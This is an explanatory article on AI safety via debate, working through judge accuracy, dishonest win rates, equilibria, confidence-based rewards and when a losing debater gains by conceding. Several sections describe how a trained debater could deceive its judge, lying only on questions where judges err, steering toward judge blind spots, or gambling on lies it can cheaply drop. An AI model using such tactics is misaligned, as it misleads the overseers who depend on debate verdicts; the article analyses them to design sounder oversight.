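# Win rates in AI debate: when a dishonest debater should concede, and the 50 percent guessing baseline

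## What is an AI debate, and what does a win rate measure?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge picks a winner, which receives the reward. A judge who could not find the right answer alone may still be able to tell which side has the better argument, particularly when each side has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

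### The 2018 game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the method as a game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

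The last step makes the game zero-sum, meaning that whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If Alice's chance of winning rises from 60 to 70 percent, Bob's falls from 40 to 30. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives the debaters payoffs of P and 1 − P, where P is the probability that the judge accepts the claim under debate. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, use utilities u₁ and u₂ = −u₁. For a plain win or loss, the two notations differ only in scale, so the same strategies are best under both.

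Irving and colleagues kept the debaters in conflict because rewarding both whenever both act honestly would require a definition of honesty, which nobody has. Without that conflict, the two could also settle on statements that sound consistent but are both false.

Debates during training shape which answers the system gives. Once training has finished, the system can stop after step 2, answering a user's question without a debate. Training uses self-play, in which two copies of one model argue the two sides and the training algorithm strengthens whatever the winning copy did. AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. Self-play also keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice might lie in ways that Bob could not refute.

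Debate relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting, and the training runs so far give some cause for worry. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes hacking the judge as the default outcome unless extra measures restrict the debaters.

Researchers can also run debates without training the debaters, by prompting existing models to argue and seeing whether the judge gets more questions right. Much of the experimental work takes this form. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, made about 5 million model calls but trained no debaters, and they cautioned that win rates from such experiments give little evidence about debate as a training method. Prompted debaters mostly do what the prompt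 asks and have not adapted to whatever the rules reward, as trained debaters would.

### One debate, from question to verdict

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play a small version of the game. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, which the judge does not see. The debaters can write whatever they like and draw rectangles on the image. Each may also reveal one pixel to the judge over the whole debate, and neither can lie about a revealed pixel.

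Suppose a photograph shows a cat, but the judge has not seen it. Alice says it shows a cat, and Bob says it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and writes that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob cannot agree, so he tells a second lie, that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would leave green at the top or the bottom of the rectangle. They keep narrowing the disagreement until it concerns a single pixel for which Bob has no plausible story. Alice reveals the pixel, and the judge rules for Alice.

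The judge needed very little skill because Bob's claims had to be consistent, Alice could choose which ones to challenge, and the judge had to check only the last point. In the 2018 game, a debater who sees no way to change the judge's mind may resign, though whether resigning benefits the debater depends on the scoring. Irving and colleagues reported that lying in this game was extremely difficult, but they had only played it informally, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

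### Honest and dishonest debaters, assigned and chosen positions

In this example, Alice is the honest debater, who truthfully defends the correct answer, and Bob is the dishonest debater, who defends a wrong one. A model that sincerely mistakes a cat for a dog also counts as dishonest, because that label depends on whether the answer is wrong, not on what the debater believes.

Bob may well have argued for the dog because the experimenters told him to. Irving and colleagues recommended assigning sides at random in this game, since two people who chose their own sides might both be honest, and the debate would then test nothing. Many later experiments also assign positions. The instructions to an AI debater in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) include the sentence "You are not allowed to concede your answer", and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*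 (2026) still defines debate by fixed, opposing positions.

In the training proposal, by contrast, Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose what to argue for, even if they choose the same thing (under the heading "No one is forced to lie"). That way no debater's job is to fool the judge, and the designers do not deliberately train a system to deceive.

An experiment with assigned positions tests only a premise of the training proposal. If the honest debater beats every dishonest one, a debater free to choose its position would do well to choose the truth. This follows only if the dishonest debaters in the experiment lie about as well as trained ones would, and there is some reason to doubt that. Kenton and colleagues note that their models had already been trained for honesty, which may have handicapped whichever copy had to defend the wrong answer.

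They also tried open debate, in which one debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer it prefers and its opponent argues for the other. They reused the assigned debates rather than holding new ones, and labelled as protagonist whichever debater was defending the answer that the model gave when asked directly. They left for future work a version in which both debaters choose freely.

### When judge accuracy and the dishonest win rate are the same number

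Take the simplest case: one honest debater, one dishonest debater, and a judge who must pick one of them. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, a report on debates between people at OpenAI in 2019, made this explicit in their rules by telling the judge that exactly one player was trying to be helpful and make true claims. The judge is right when the honest debater wins and wrong when the dishonest one does. There is no third possibility, so

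judge accuracy = 1 − dishonest win rate.

The first debate experiment, also by Irving and colleagues, fits this pattern. The debaters saw a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard image collection. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in all, to a small image classifier that served as judge. The classifier chose whichever of the two named digits it rated more likely. The honest debater won 88.9 percent of the time, so judge accuracy was 88.9 percent and the dishonest win rate was 11.1 percent. For each image, the experimenters tried all nine false digits and gave the dishonest debater the win if any of them worked, so the 11.1 percent is the success rate of the best available lie. A dishonest win rate always depends on which lies are used, and a randomly chosen lie would presumably have done worse.

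The identity breaks down in several ordinary situations.

Suppose the honest debater wins 60 out of 100 debates, the dishonest debater wins 20, and 20 are draws. The dishonest win rate is 20 percent, but the judge identified the right answer in 60 debates, not 80. Kovařík and Carey's model breaks ties at random, which would raise the expected number of right answers to 70.

**Two honest or two dishonest debaters.** When debaters choose their own positions, both may defend the correct answer. The judge then endorses a correct answer whoever wins. Both may also defend wrong answers, and then no verdict can be right. Let b be the share of questions on which both are honest, m the share on which exactly one is, and d the dishonest win rate in those mixed debates. With no draws,

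judge accuracy = b + m(1 − d).

If d is 25 percent, b is 50 percent and m is 40 percent, accuracy is 80 percent. If the shares of doubly honest and doubly dishonest debates are swapped, so that b is 10 percent, accuracy drops to 40 percent. It drops because the debaters bring different answers, while the judge's skill and the dishonest win rate stay the same.

Some debate protocols have only one proposed answer. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice defends a piece of work and Bob looks for flaws in it. Judge accuracy then measures how well the judge sorts good proposals from bad ones, not how good the proposals are. If three of Alice's ten proposals are correct and the judge sorts all ten correctly, judge accuracy is 100 percent, but Alice is right only 30 percent of the time. When a proposal is correct, an honest Bob has nothing to argue against.

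Li and colleagues also give an example in which an honest debater loses most of the time and the method still works. The judge will accept Alice's claim if a majority of published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If her claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of the ones she counts in her favour. Bob picks one of the papers she counts as support at random, and the judge checks it. In the worst case Bob catches her one time in four, so the dishonest win rate for a single run is 75 percent. But an honest Alice is never caught, so one catch is enough to reject the claim. Over 16 independent runs, the chance that a lie survives every time is 0.75 to the power of 16, or about 1 percent. This assumes that the judge is right about each paper.

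### Why a model wins 50 percent of debates against itself

Papers on debate also report a win rate for each model rather than each side. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, define it as the share of questions on which the judge picks that model's answer. They run each match twice, with the sides swapped, and average the results because some answers are easier to defend than others. They call a model more persuasive than its opponent if its average is above one half.

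When a model debates a copy of itself and the judge is right 80 percent of the time, the copy with the correct answer wins 80 percent of the debates and the copy with the wrong answer wins 20 percent. The model's average win rate is therefore 50 percent. The same holds for any judge accuracy a, since ½a + ½(1 − a) = ½. A model that persuades the judge of the wrong answer 80 percent of the time has the same win rate as one that helps the judge reach the right answer 80 percent of the time. Any advantage from speaking second also cancels, because the model speaks in both positions.

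The overall win rate in self-play therefore carries no information about truth. It can stay at 50 percent throughout training whether the model is learning honesty or deceit. Khan and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring persuasiveness in matches between different models and judge accuracy in matches between copies of the same model. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, do much the same with successive versions of one model. They have each version debate every other, rate the versions with Elo, the system used to rank chess players, and use each rating to calculate that version's chance of beating an average debater. The question is then whether judge accuracy rises with that chance.

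### Equilibrium

Since training pushes each debater towards whatever wins, what matters in the end is where the pushing stops. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only their own. Suppose the dishonest win rate is 30 percent, and each debater decides beforehand whether to defend the truth or a lie. Alice's chances of winning are:

| | Bob tells the truth | Bob lies |
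|---|---|---|
| **Alice tells the truth** | 50% | 70% |
| **Alice lies** | 30% | 50% |

If both debaters tell the truth, one who switches to lying drops from a 50 percent win rate to 30 percent, so neither switches. If both lie, either can raise their win rate from 50 to 70 percent by switching to the truth. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to be honest. If a dishonest debater instead won 60 percent of debates against an honest one, both would lie at equilibrium, and each would still win half the time.

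In the table, honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is Alice's best choice whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues prove a similar property for their protocol. An earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed only that every dishonest strategy has some winning reply, which may depend on that strategy in complicated ways. Li and colleagues argue that training finds dominant strategies much more reliably than it finds such replies.

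Irving and colleagues hoped that in every equilibrium of the full game, both debaters would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. To turn this hope into something one can calculate, Kovařík and Carey defined the debate error as the distance between the winning answer and the true one when both debaters play an equilibrium strategy.

Any rule for running or scoring a debate raises two questions: how often the judge is right, and whether a debater who could have defended the true answer gets a higher reward for defending a false one. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes measuring the second directly, as the difference between the reward for arguing the true answer and the reward for arguing the false one. A good score on accuracy does not guarantee a good score on this measure. In the open debates of Kenton and colleagues, the protagonist chose the correct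 answer on 84 percent of the questions where the debaters had no source text hidden from the judge. A judge who always sided with the protagonist would be right on 84 percent of those questions, but would give the protagonist the same reward for arguing a false answer as for arguing the true one.

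## When is 50 percent the right baseline for a judge?

A judge who flips a fair coin without reading the debate rewards a false answer as much as a true one. If Alice defends the correct answer and Bob a wrong one, the coin picks Alice half the time, so the judge is right 50 percent of the time, whatever either debater says. This result assumes only that exactly one of the two answers is correct, and it doesn't depend on human psychology or the debaters' skill.

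The drawback of a judge that guesses at random is that each debater wins half the time whatever it does. A table of win rates for each pair of strategies would show 50 percent in every cell, so every pair would be an equilibrium. Training that reinforces whatever the winner did would reinforce lies as often as true statements.

Deciding a debate by coin flip also helps whichever side is behind. If Bob would win 20 percent of debates before an attentive judge, a coin flip raises his chance to 50 percent. A debater who expects to lose therefore has a reason to look for any step in the rules that a blind guess can decide, such as some kinds of cross-examination challenge.

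### How a judge who reads the debate can do worse

Reading the debate does not always help the judge. Irving and colleagues give the example of two debaters arguing over whether a coin landed heads or tails when the judge never sees the coin. The judge can expect to be right at most 50 percent of the time.

A judge who reads the debate can also score below 50 percent, because the arguments can be misleading. In the early debates that Barnes and colleagues ran, dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not get reliable results. If such tactics make the wrong answer look better more often than not, the judge will be right less often than by guessing.

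The danger is easiest to see in consultancy, where one AI argues for an answer without an opponent. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the AI judge in one experiment believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. Suppose it did so whether the consultant was right or wrong, and half the consultants were wrong. The judge would then be correct in 90 percent of the cases where the consultant was right and 10 percent of the cases where the consultant was wrong, or 50 percent overall. Flipping a coin would be just as accurate, but a consultant arguing for the wrong answer would succeed only 50 percent of the time instead of 90 percent.

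A judge who discovered that only 30 percent of their verdicts were right could reverse them all and be right 70 percent of the time. This works on a fixed set of transcripts, but in training the debaters would learn that unconvincing arguments now win and start making them.

### The condition that makes honesty pay

Barnes and colleagues state that for training to favour honesty, the judge must prefer the honest debater more than half the time against every dishonest strategy, which makes optimal play honest.

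The earlier table, with its 30 percent dishonest win rate, is one case of this. More generally, suppose there is only one honest strategy and the judge doesn't favour either seat. Either debater can then win at least 50 percent of the time by being honest, and since their chances add up to 100 percent, each wins exactly half at equilibrium. But if Bob lied even some of the time, an honest Alice would win more than half, so neither debater lies at equilibrium. If there are several honest strategies, the same result holds if one of them beats every lie and at least breaks even against the other honest ones.

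A win rate of 51 percent would satisfy the condition, even though the judge would be wrong in 49 percent of debates between an honest and a dishonest debater. Whether that error rate matters depends on the purpose of the debate. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes training methods that make honesty the model's best policy from mechanisms that catch a model's false statements while it is in use. For training, 51 percent could be enough in principle, since both debaters end up defending correct answers, but for catching false statements it is barely better than guessing.

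Barnes and colleagues nevertheless aimed for judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time, with at most ten minutes per debate. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and a high target is also quicker to test. A coin-flipping judge gets at least nine of ten debates right only about 1 percent of the time, so ten debates are enough to be informative. Distinguishing 51 percent accuracy from 50 percent with similar confidence takes on the order of 10,000 debates.

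### Why an average win rate cannot establish it

The condition covers every dishonest strategy, but experiments usually report an average over strategies. Suppose Bob has ten possible lies. Nine win 10 percent of the time, and the tenth wins 60 percent. If he picks at random, he wins 15 percent of debates, and the judge looks good, with 85 percent accuracy. But training would push Bob towards the tenth lie, and Alice would then do better by lying too.

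Any serious test therefore has to include a search for the best lie. Barnes and colleagues planned to try harder to break debates whenever they seemed to work, by running more of them, using harder questions, inviting attacks from insiders and outsiders, and possibly offering a cash bounty. Their rules also did not specify which disputed objection the next round should be about, so to be conservative they let the dishonest debater choose.

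Averaging over questions hides a similar problem. Imagine 100 questions. On 90 of them the best lie wins 10 percent of the time, and on the other ten it wins 80 percent. The average dishonest win rate is 17 percent, which looks safe. But a debater sees the question before choosing what to argue. It can tell the truth on the 90 questions and lie on the ten, and against an always-honest opponent it will win

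0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80% = 53%

of debates. This mostly honest strategy counts as a dishonest strategy, and it beats honesty, so the condition fails. Training would produce a system that is truthful on nine questions in ten and false on exactly those where people are easiest to fool.

The averages can also mislead within a single debate. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), considers debates that end with the judge answering one small question. A judge might get only one in a thousand of the questions people normally encounter wrong, but trained debaters could steer their debates towards that question.

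The institute's partial remedy is to let Bob, who is trying to refute Alice's claim, overwrite the judge's answers on a small share ε of questions. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. Someone still has to decide whether ε is a share of the questions people normally meet or of the questions debates tend to end on. Researchers can identify the second set by watching trained debaters, but they still have to assume how often the judge errs on it. That seems to me the hard part, since a judge's record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of its error rate on these.

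### Telling the judge that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues told their judges to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest, which makes judging much easier. If the judge finds compelling evidence that one debater has lied, that debater loses, and if both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can take it as true. Looking for a lie is often easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

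Without the assumption, catching a debater in a lie may be only weak evidence about whose answer is right. abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, points out that this happens when both sides argue badly. A judge who votes for the likelier answer may then not reward the debater who exposed the lie.

The assumption is false whenever both debaters lie, but Barnes and colleagues think this doesn't matter at optimal play. The over-50-percent condition applies only to debates between an honest and a dishonest debater. If both lie, either could do better by switching to honesty, no matter how the judge decides between two liars, so those verdicts can't create a dishonest equilibrium.

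They were less sure about training, which has to reach the equilibrium from a different starting point. Early on, both copies of the model may lie constantly. If the judge reliably prefers only complete honesty, a debater who cuts its false claims from five in ten to one in ten may gain nothing, because both debaters are still lying. Without a reward for being less dishonest, the model may never discover the fully honest strategy that would win.

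A commenter on the writeup saw hope in ending debates when one side catches the other in a lie, because the more blatant liar will usually lose. Suppose the debaters alternate, Alice speaks first, one in ten of her statements is false, half of Bob's are, and the other side exposes every false statement at once. Alice is then caught first only 18 percent of the time, so she wins 82 percent of debates and the reward favours lying less. As the commenter noted, a lot depends on how judges treat lies about irrelevant points. If any false statement loses the debate, debaters will hunt for trivial errors. But if judges ignore irrelevant ones, a debater caught in a lie will argue that the point was irrelevant.

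### What a judge could do without the debate

Random guessing is the weakest of several baselines. Barnes and colleagues originally planned to compare debate with the judge's accuracy after seeing only the question, and with the judge's accuracy after also reading a single explanation, which might support either the correct answer or an incorrect one. Beating the first baseline would mean that the judge learned something from the debate. The second is harder to beat because even a single explanation can contain useful facts, and beating it suggests that having an opponent helps.

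A judge who sees only the question may already know the answer or be able to guess it from the wording. If such judges are right 70 percent of the time, a debate that leaves them at 65 percent has made them less accurate, even though 65 percent is well above chance. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* largely avoided this problem by using questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Before the debate began, judges put the chance of each answer between 45 and 55 percent in 91 percent of cases, so the baseline for judges who saw only the question was close to 50 percent.

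The baseline also depends on the number of options, because a blind guess among k equally likely options is right 1/k of the time. The story questions came with four options, which would give a baseline of 25 percent. The experimenters kept only the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, raising the baseline to 50 percent.

In the digit experiment by Irving and colleagues, the classifier was right 48.2 percent of the time when it saw four pixels without a debate, far above the 10 percent expected from guessing blindly among ten digits. Debate raised its accuracy to 85.2 percent. Part of the gain came from narrowing the choice to two digits, since a coin flip between them would be right 50 percent of the time.

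Unequal base rates cause more trouble. If 70 percent of the answers that reach a judge are correct, a judge who flips a fair coin is still right half the time, but one who accepts every answer is right 70 percent of the time without reading the debate. The same thing can happen when debaters choose their own answers in turn. abramdemski worries that a well-trained first debater will usually take the correct answer, which leaves the second to defend a worse one. A judge who notices this can score well by trusting whoever went first, and the first debater then gains nothing extra by being honest. Hiding the order from the judge would help, as long as the debaters can't find a way to reveal it.

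### Macro-F1

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) deals with unequal base rates. In its experiments, one AI (the proposer) solves a programming or logic problem, another (the critic) agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker AI judges whether the solution is correct. The stronger models working alone solved between 60.5 and 73.7 percent of the problems, depending on the model and the task, so a judge who accepted every solution would look fairly accurate. Consultancy, in which the judge hears a one-sided defence of the solution, makes this worse because it pushes judges towards agreeing.

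They therefore report macro-F1. F1 measures how well a judge handles one class of answers, for example the correct ones. It is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of answers the judge rightly puts in the class, FP the number the judge wrongly puts there, and FN the number that belong there but that the judge leaves out. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for wrong answers, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one.

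Suppose three judges grade the same 100 solutions, of which 70 are correct and 30 are wrong. The first judge accepts all of them. The second flips a coin for each one. The third reads carefully, accepting 50 of the correct solutions and rejecting 20 of the wrong ones.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1, correct answers | F1, wrong answers | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 | 50% |
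| Flips a coin | 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 50% |
| Reads carefully | 70% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 69% |

Accuracy does not distinguish the first judge from the third, but macro-F1 clearly does. The difference matters for training because a judge who accepts everything rewards every error. Elasky and colleagues argue that accepting a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a correct one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a wrongful rejection only withholds a reward.

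Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because its chance level is not 0.5. Without reading anything, a judge who flips a coin scores 0.48 and a judge who accepts everything scores 0.41. Part of a rise in macro-F1 can therefore come from a judge simply saying "wrong" more often.

Balanced accuracy, in the last column, avoids this. It averages the share of correct answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, so any judge who ignores the content should score 50 percent. Khan and colleagues did the equivalent for their human judges in consultancy. Random assignment could give one judge more honest consultants than another, so they worked out each judge's accuracy separately for honest and dishonest consultants and averaged the two. When base rates are unequal and 50 percent is meant to represent a judge who knows nothing, I would want to see balanced accuracy alongside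 macro-F1.

### Rewards based on the judge's confidence

A judge can also report a probability instead of picking a winner. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (Bowman, 2023) describes a scheme in which the debaters' rewards depend on that probability. If the judge is 75 percent confident in Alice's answer, Alice gets a small positive reward and Bob a small negative one. The simplest formula that fits this description gives Alice 2p − 1 and Bob 1 − 2p, where p is the judge's probability for Alice's answer. If the judge reports 50 percent, both debaters get zero, which is also their average reward when a coin flip decides the debate and the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

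*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* uses a logarithmic score instead. Each debater receives log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer, so both receive −1 if the judge reports 50 percent.

| Judge's probability for Alice | Simple formula: Alice, Bob | Logarithmic score: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| 75% | +0.5, −0.5 | −0.42, −2 |
| 90% | +0.8, −0.8 | −0.15, −3.32 |

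The logarithmic score is not zero-sum, because the two debaters' scores add up to −2 when the judge is undecided and to less otherwise. Compared with a 50 percent report, Alice can gain at most one point, while Bob's possible loss has no limit. A debater would therefore prefer a 50 percent report, which scores −1, to an even gamble between a 90 percent report and a 10 percent one, which averages −1.74. Under the simple formula, the two are worth the same.

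Rewarding debaters according to the judge's confidence gives training more information than a plain verdict does. A debater who raises the judge's probability from 20 to 40 percent is rewarded, even though a judge who had to choose would still rule against that debater. But this method still rewards persuasion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0 percent after consultancy and by 9.9 percent after debate.

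Bowman wants judges to answer 50-50 if Alice hasn't made a complete case, even when she argued better. He accepts that many debates will end this way, provided the judge is right in the ones that are resolved. That makes sense for someone who needs reliable answers, but when the judge's answer sets the training reward, it can give Bob a reason to stop Alice from finishing her case. If he expects the judge to end at 20 percent for his answer, he would get −0.6 under the simple formula, and stopping her raises that to zero.

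The judges in the story experiment were scored separately from the debaters. A judge's score was log₂ of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they chose to continue. A judge maximises their expected score by reporting their true belief. A completely undecided judge scores −1 by stopping, and gains from another round only if they expect it to make them at least about 63 percent confident in one of the answers. The experimenters deliberately left the length penalty out of the debaters' scores, because it would have given a debater who expected to lose a reason to lose faster.

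## When does it pay a losing debater to concede?

A debater who is losing can argue to the end or concede. Conceding saves the judge time and usually shows which answer is wrong, so designers might want to encourage it by penalizing it less than losing. But a lighter penalty also makes it less risky to start lying.

### The concession threshold

Suppose Bob gets +R for winning, −L for losing and −C for conceding, and his chance of winning if he argues to the end is w. On average, arguing on is worth

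wR − (1 − w)L,

and conceding is worth −C. Conceding is better if −C is larger than wR − (1 − w)L. Adding L to both sides gives L − C > w(R + L), so Bob should concede when

w < (L − C) / (R + L).

The right-hand side is the payoff for conceding on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. With R = L = 1, it simplifies to (1 − C)/2.

| Conceding counts as | C | Bob concedes if his chance of winning is below |
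|---|---|---|
| a loss | 1 | 0% (so never) |
| half a loss | 0.5 | 25% |
| a draw | 0 | 50% |

If conceding counts as a loss, Bob has no reason to do it. Even with a one in a hundred chance of winning, his expected score is −0.98 if he keeps arguing and −1 if he concedes. If conceding counts as a draw, he should concede as soon as he is more likely to lose than to win. The same 50 percent threshold applies to any other way of getting a draw, such as making an argument too long for anyone to check.

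Zero-sum scoring doesn't determine what C should be. If Bob loses 0.5 by conceding, Alice gets 0.5 instead of the 1 she would have got for winning. Under the usual rule, however, conceding counts as losing. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (abramdemski, 2020) points out that a dishonest debater then has an incentive to attack every honest argument, even if the chance of winning is slim.

The chance may not be slim. If every argument has some reply that convinces the judge until the next reply comes, the debate goes to whoever speaks last. A debater who has run out of honest arguments can then swap a certain loss for a 50 percent chance by making dishonest ones. Rohin Shah, replying in the comments, objected that a dishonest debater's willingness to keep going doesn't mean it will win. If the dishonest replies run out before the debate ends, the honest debater gets the last word. abramdemski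 agreed that honesty would win in that case, and the two also agreed that if convincing replies never run out, nothing in the game separates honest play from dishonest play. Their disagreement was therefore about w, Bob's chance of winning, and left the threshold itself untouched. (The post also proposes scoring each exchange separately, with a larger penalty for a refuted argument than the reward for refuting one.)

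Penalizing debaters for time also raises the threshold. If arguing carries a penalty of k, Bob should concede when w is below (L − C + k)/(R + L). With a penalty of 0.1, he would concede below 5 percent even if conceding counted as a full loss. But the same penalty would push an honest debater who is losing to concede.

### How cheap concession can make lying pay

The numbers in this example are invented. Bob lies on 100 questions, and Alice defends the correct answer on all of them. Forty of his lies are weak and win 10 percent of the time, 40 are middling and win 30 percent of the time, and 20 are strong and win 80 percent of the time. Bob can't tell beforehand how good a lie is, but he finds out early in the debate and can then concede. Assume for now that Alice never concedes and that the judge rules for her whenever Bob concedes.

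| C | Lies on which Bob concedes | Debates in which the judge identifies the correct side | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 68% | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | weak | 72% | −0.24 |
| 0 | weak and middling | 84% | +0.12 |

At C = 0.5, for example, Bob concedes the 40 debates with weak lies. The judge gets 28 of the 40 middling ones right and four of the 20 strong ones, which makes 72 in total. Bob's average payoff is

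0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.24.

Telling the truth would average zero, so lying is worse at C = 1 and C = 0.5 but better at C = 0, the rule with the most accurate verdicts.

If Bob can concede without penalty, he can try a lie, drop it if the debate goes badly, and collect the reward if it goes well.

If Bob could recognise the strong lies in advance, he would lie on those 20 questions, tell the truth on the other 80, and never need to concede. He would average +0.12 whatever the value of C. A large penalty for conceding therefore deters only the lies that Bob tells as a gamble. Training should make debaters better at predicting the judge, so I expect this deterrent to weaken over time. Only a judge who does better on those 20 questions would prevent the strong lies from winning.

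A penalty for conceding, C, between 0 and 0.5 looks attractive here. At C = 0.3, Bob concedes when his chance of winning is below 35 percent. He still concedes on all the weak and middling lies, and the judge identifies the correct side in 84 percent of debates, but Bob's average score is −0.12. His average from lying is positive only if C is below 0.15. The designers have to know how often each kind of lie works to choose such a penalty, and training can change that. If 35 of the 100 lies were strong and Bob conceded on the rest, he would average slightly more than zero at C = 0.3.

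Alice might concede too. Against a strong lie she has only a 20 percent chance of winning, which is below the threshold for conceding at both C = 0.5 and C = 0. If she also maximizes her expected score, she will give up the correct answer on those 20 questions. At C = 0.5, the judge then identifies the correct side in 68 percent of debates, no better than when nobody concedes. At C = 0, the judge identifies it in 80 percent, but whoever is behind always concedes. Every debate then ends in a draw and both sides score zero, so training does not favour the truth over a lie.

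If people use debates to check answers, Bob's concession spares them a mistake. But once a system has been trained, it answers without a debate, so nobody is there to make it concede. It then matters whether training taught it to give the false answer, which depends on the payoffs.

### The rule against switching arguments

The 2018 game has the heaviest penalty for changing one's mind. Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees no way to change the judge's mind and resigns.

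The debate continues even if the judge already feels sure. After the opening answers, the judge may have forgotten about the passport and think Bali is obviously better. After Alice's objection, they may think Alaska is right because they have never heard of the expedited service. A resignation is more informative than the judge's confidence at either point because the debater who resigns knows what arguments are left.

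If Alice had answered Bali with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", Irving and colleagues say that Bob should win, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska and an agent that switches arguments has admitted defeat.

One reason Alice can't start again with a new answer is to keep the debate short. On a hard question, a judge can't go through every relevant consideration, such as Bali's beaches, Alaska's summers, the time of year, and Hawaii being both warm and in the United States. The debate instead follows a single line of argument, which two strong debaters have chosen as the most likely to expose a mistake. If Alice could switch to Hawaii, Bob would need time to attack Hawaii and then to propose somewhere else himself.

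The rule also gives debaters a reason to open with their best answer. If the judge can compare any two destinations, Alice can win a two-round debate only by naming the best one at the start, because Bob will otherwise name a better one. If debaters could switch freely, she could open with anything, wait for Bob's answer and then improve on it, so the advantage would go to whoever switched last.

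*Thoughts on AI safety via debate* (gworley, 2018), a forum post written soon after the paper came out, calls the lack of any way to update an answer a "critical deficiency". Debaters must commit to answers before hearing the arguments against them. If Alice has answered Alaska and Bob's suggestion of Bali makes her realise that Hawaii is better, Bob wins, but in an important sense both have lost, because the rules kept Alice from switching to the better answer she found. gworley grants that the game can pick a winner and discourage lying, but says it cannot move towards better answers. The post prefers having a single agent argue for a claim, argue against it, and then propose a new claim that fits the evidence from both sides.

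Switching answers is penalized as much as losing, so the concession threshold is zero. If Alice has even a 5 percent chance of persuading the judge that the passport will be late, she does better to keep defending Alaska than to mention Hawaii, which gives her a reason to hide what she has just learned.

Irving and colleagues admit that the rule would be unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn as they go. They defend it because they care about the equilibrium of training, where both debaters already use the best arguments available and Alice would have opened with Hawaii. gworley says debate would need to be part of a larger process that lets the agents change or be replaced, and training seems to me to be such a process. A model that loses with Alaska can try Hawaii in a later debate. But it has to find Hawaii as an opening answer on its own, because it gets no reward for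 thinking of Hawaii too late in an earlier debate.

The objection is stronger when someone runs a single debate to get advice. The verdict would be Bali, even though one debater knew of a better answer. The user could then run a second debate with Hawaii as an opening answer.

### Conceding or challenging a single objection

An honest debater can also make a small mistake that doesn't affect the answer. If admitting any mistake meant losing the debate, they would have to defend it. Barnes and colleagues let debaters concede individual objections instead.

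In each round, both debaters simultaneously write an argument of two to four claims, in at most 250 characters. Each then raises objections to the other's argument, again in at most 250 characters. An objection can target one claim or the way the claims fit together. Each debater then concedes or challenges each objection to their own argument.

- If Bob concedes an objection, it becomes part of his own argument.
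- If he challenges it, he is staking the debate on it. One of the challenged objections becomes the topic of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate.

The rounds continue up to a fixed limit. If the debaters reach the limit, or no challenged objections are left, the judge decides whether the latest claim is better with or without the objection attached.

In one example, Bob claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are really eight. Suppose he supports this by saying that there are five up to 10 and four between 10 and 20. Alice objects that there are only four up to 10. If Bob concedes, his own figures add up to eight and his main claim fails. If he challenges, the next round is about the primes up to 10. He claims that two of them are between 5 and 10, and Alice objects that there is only one. The judge can check the five numbers from 6 to 10, of which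 only 7 is prime.

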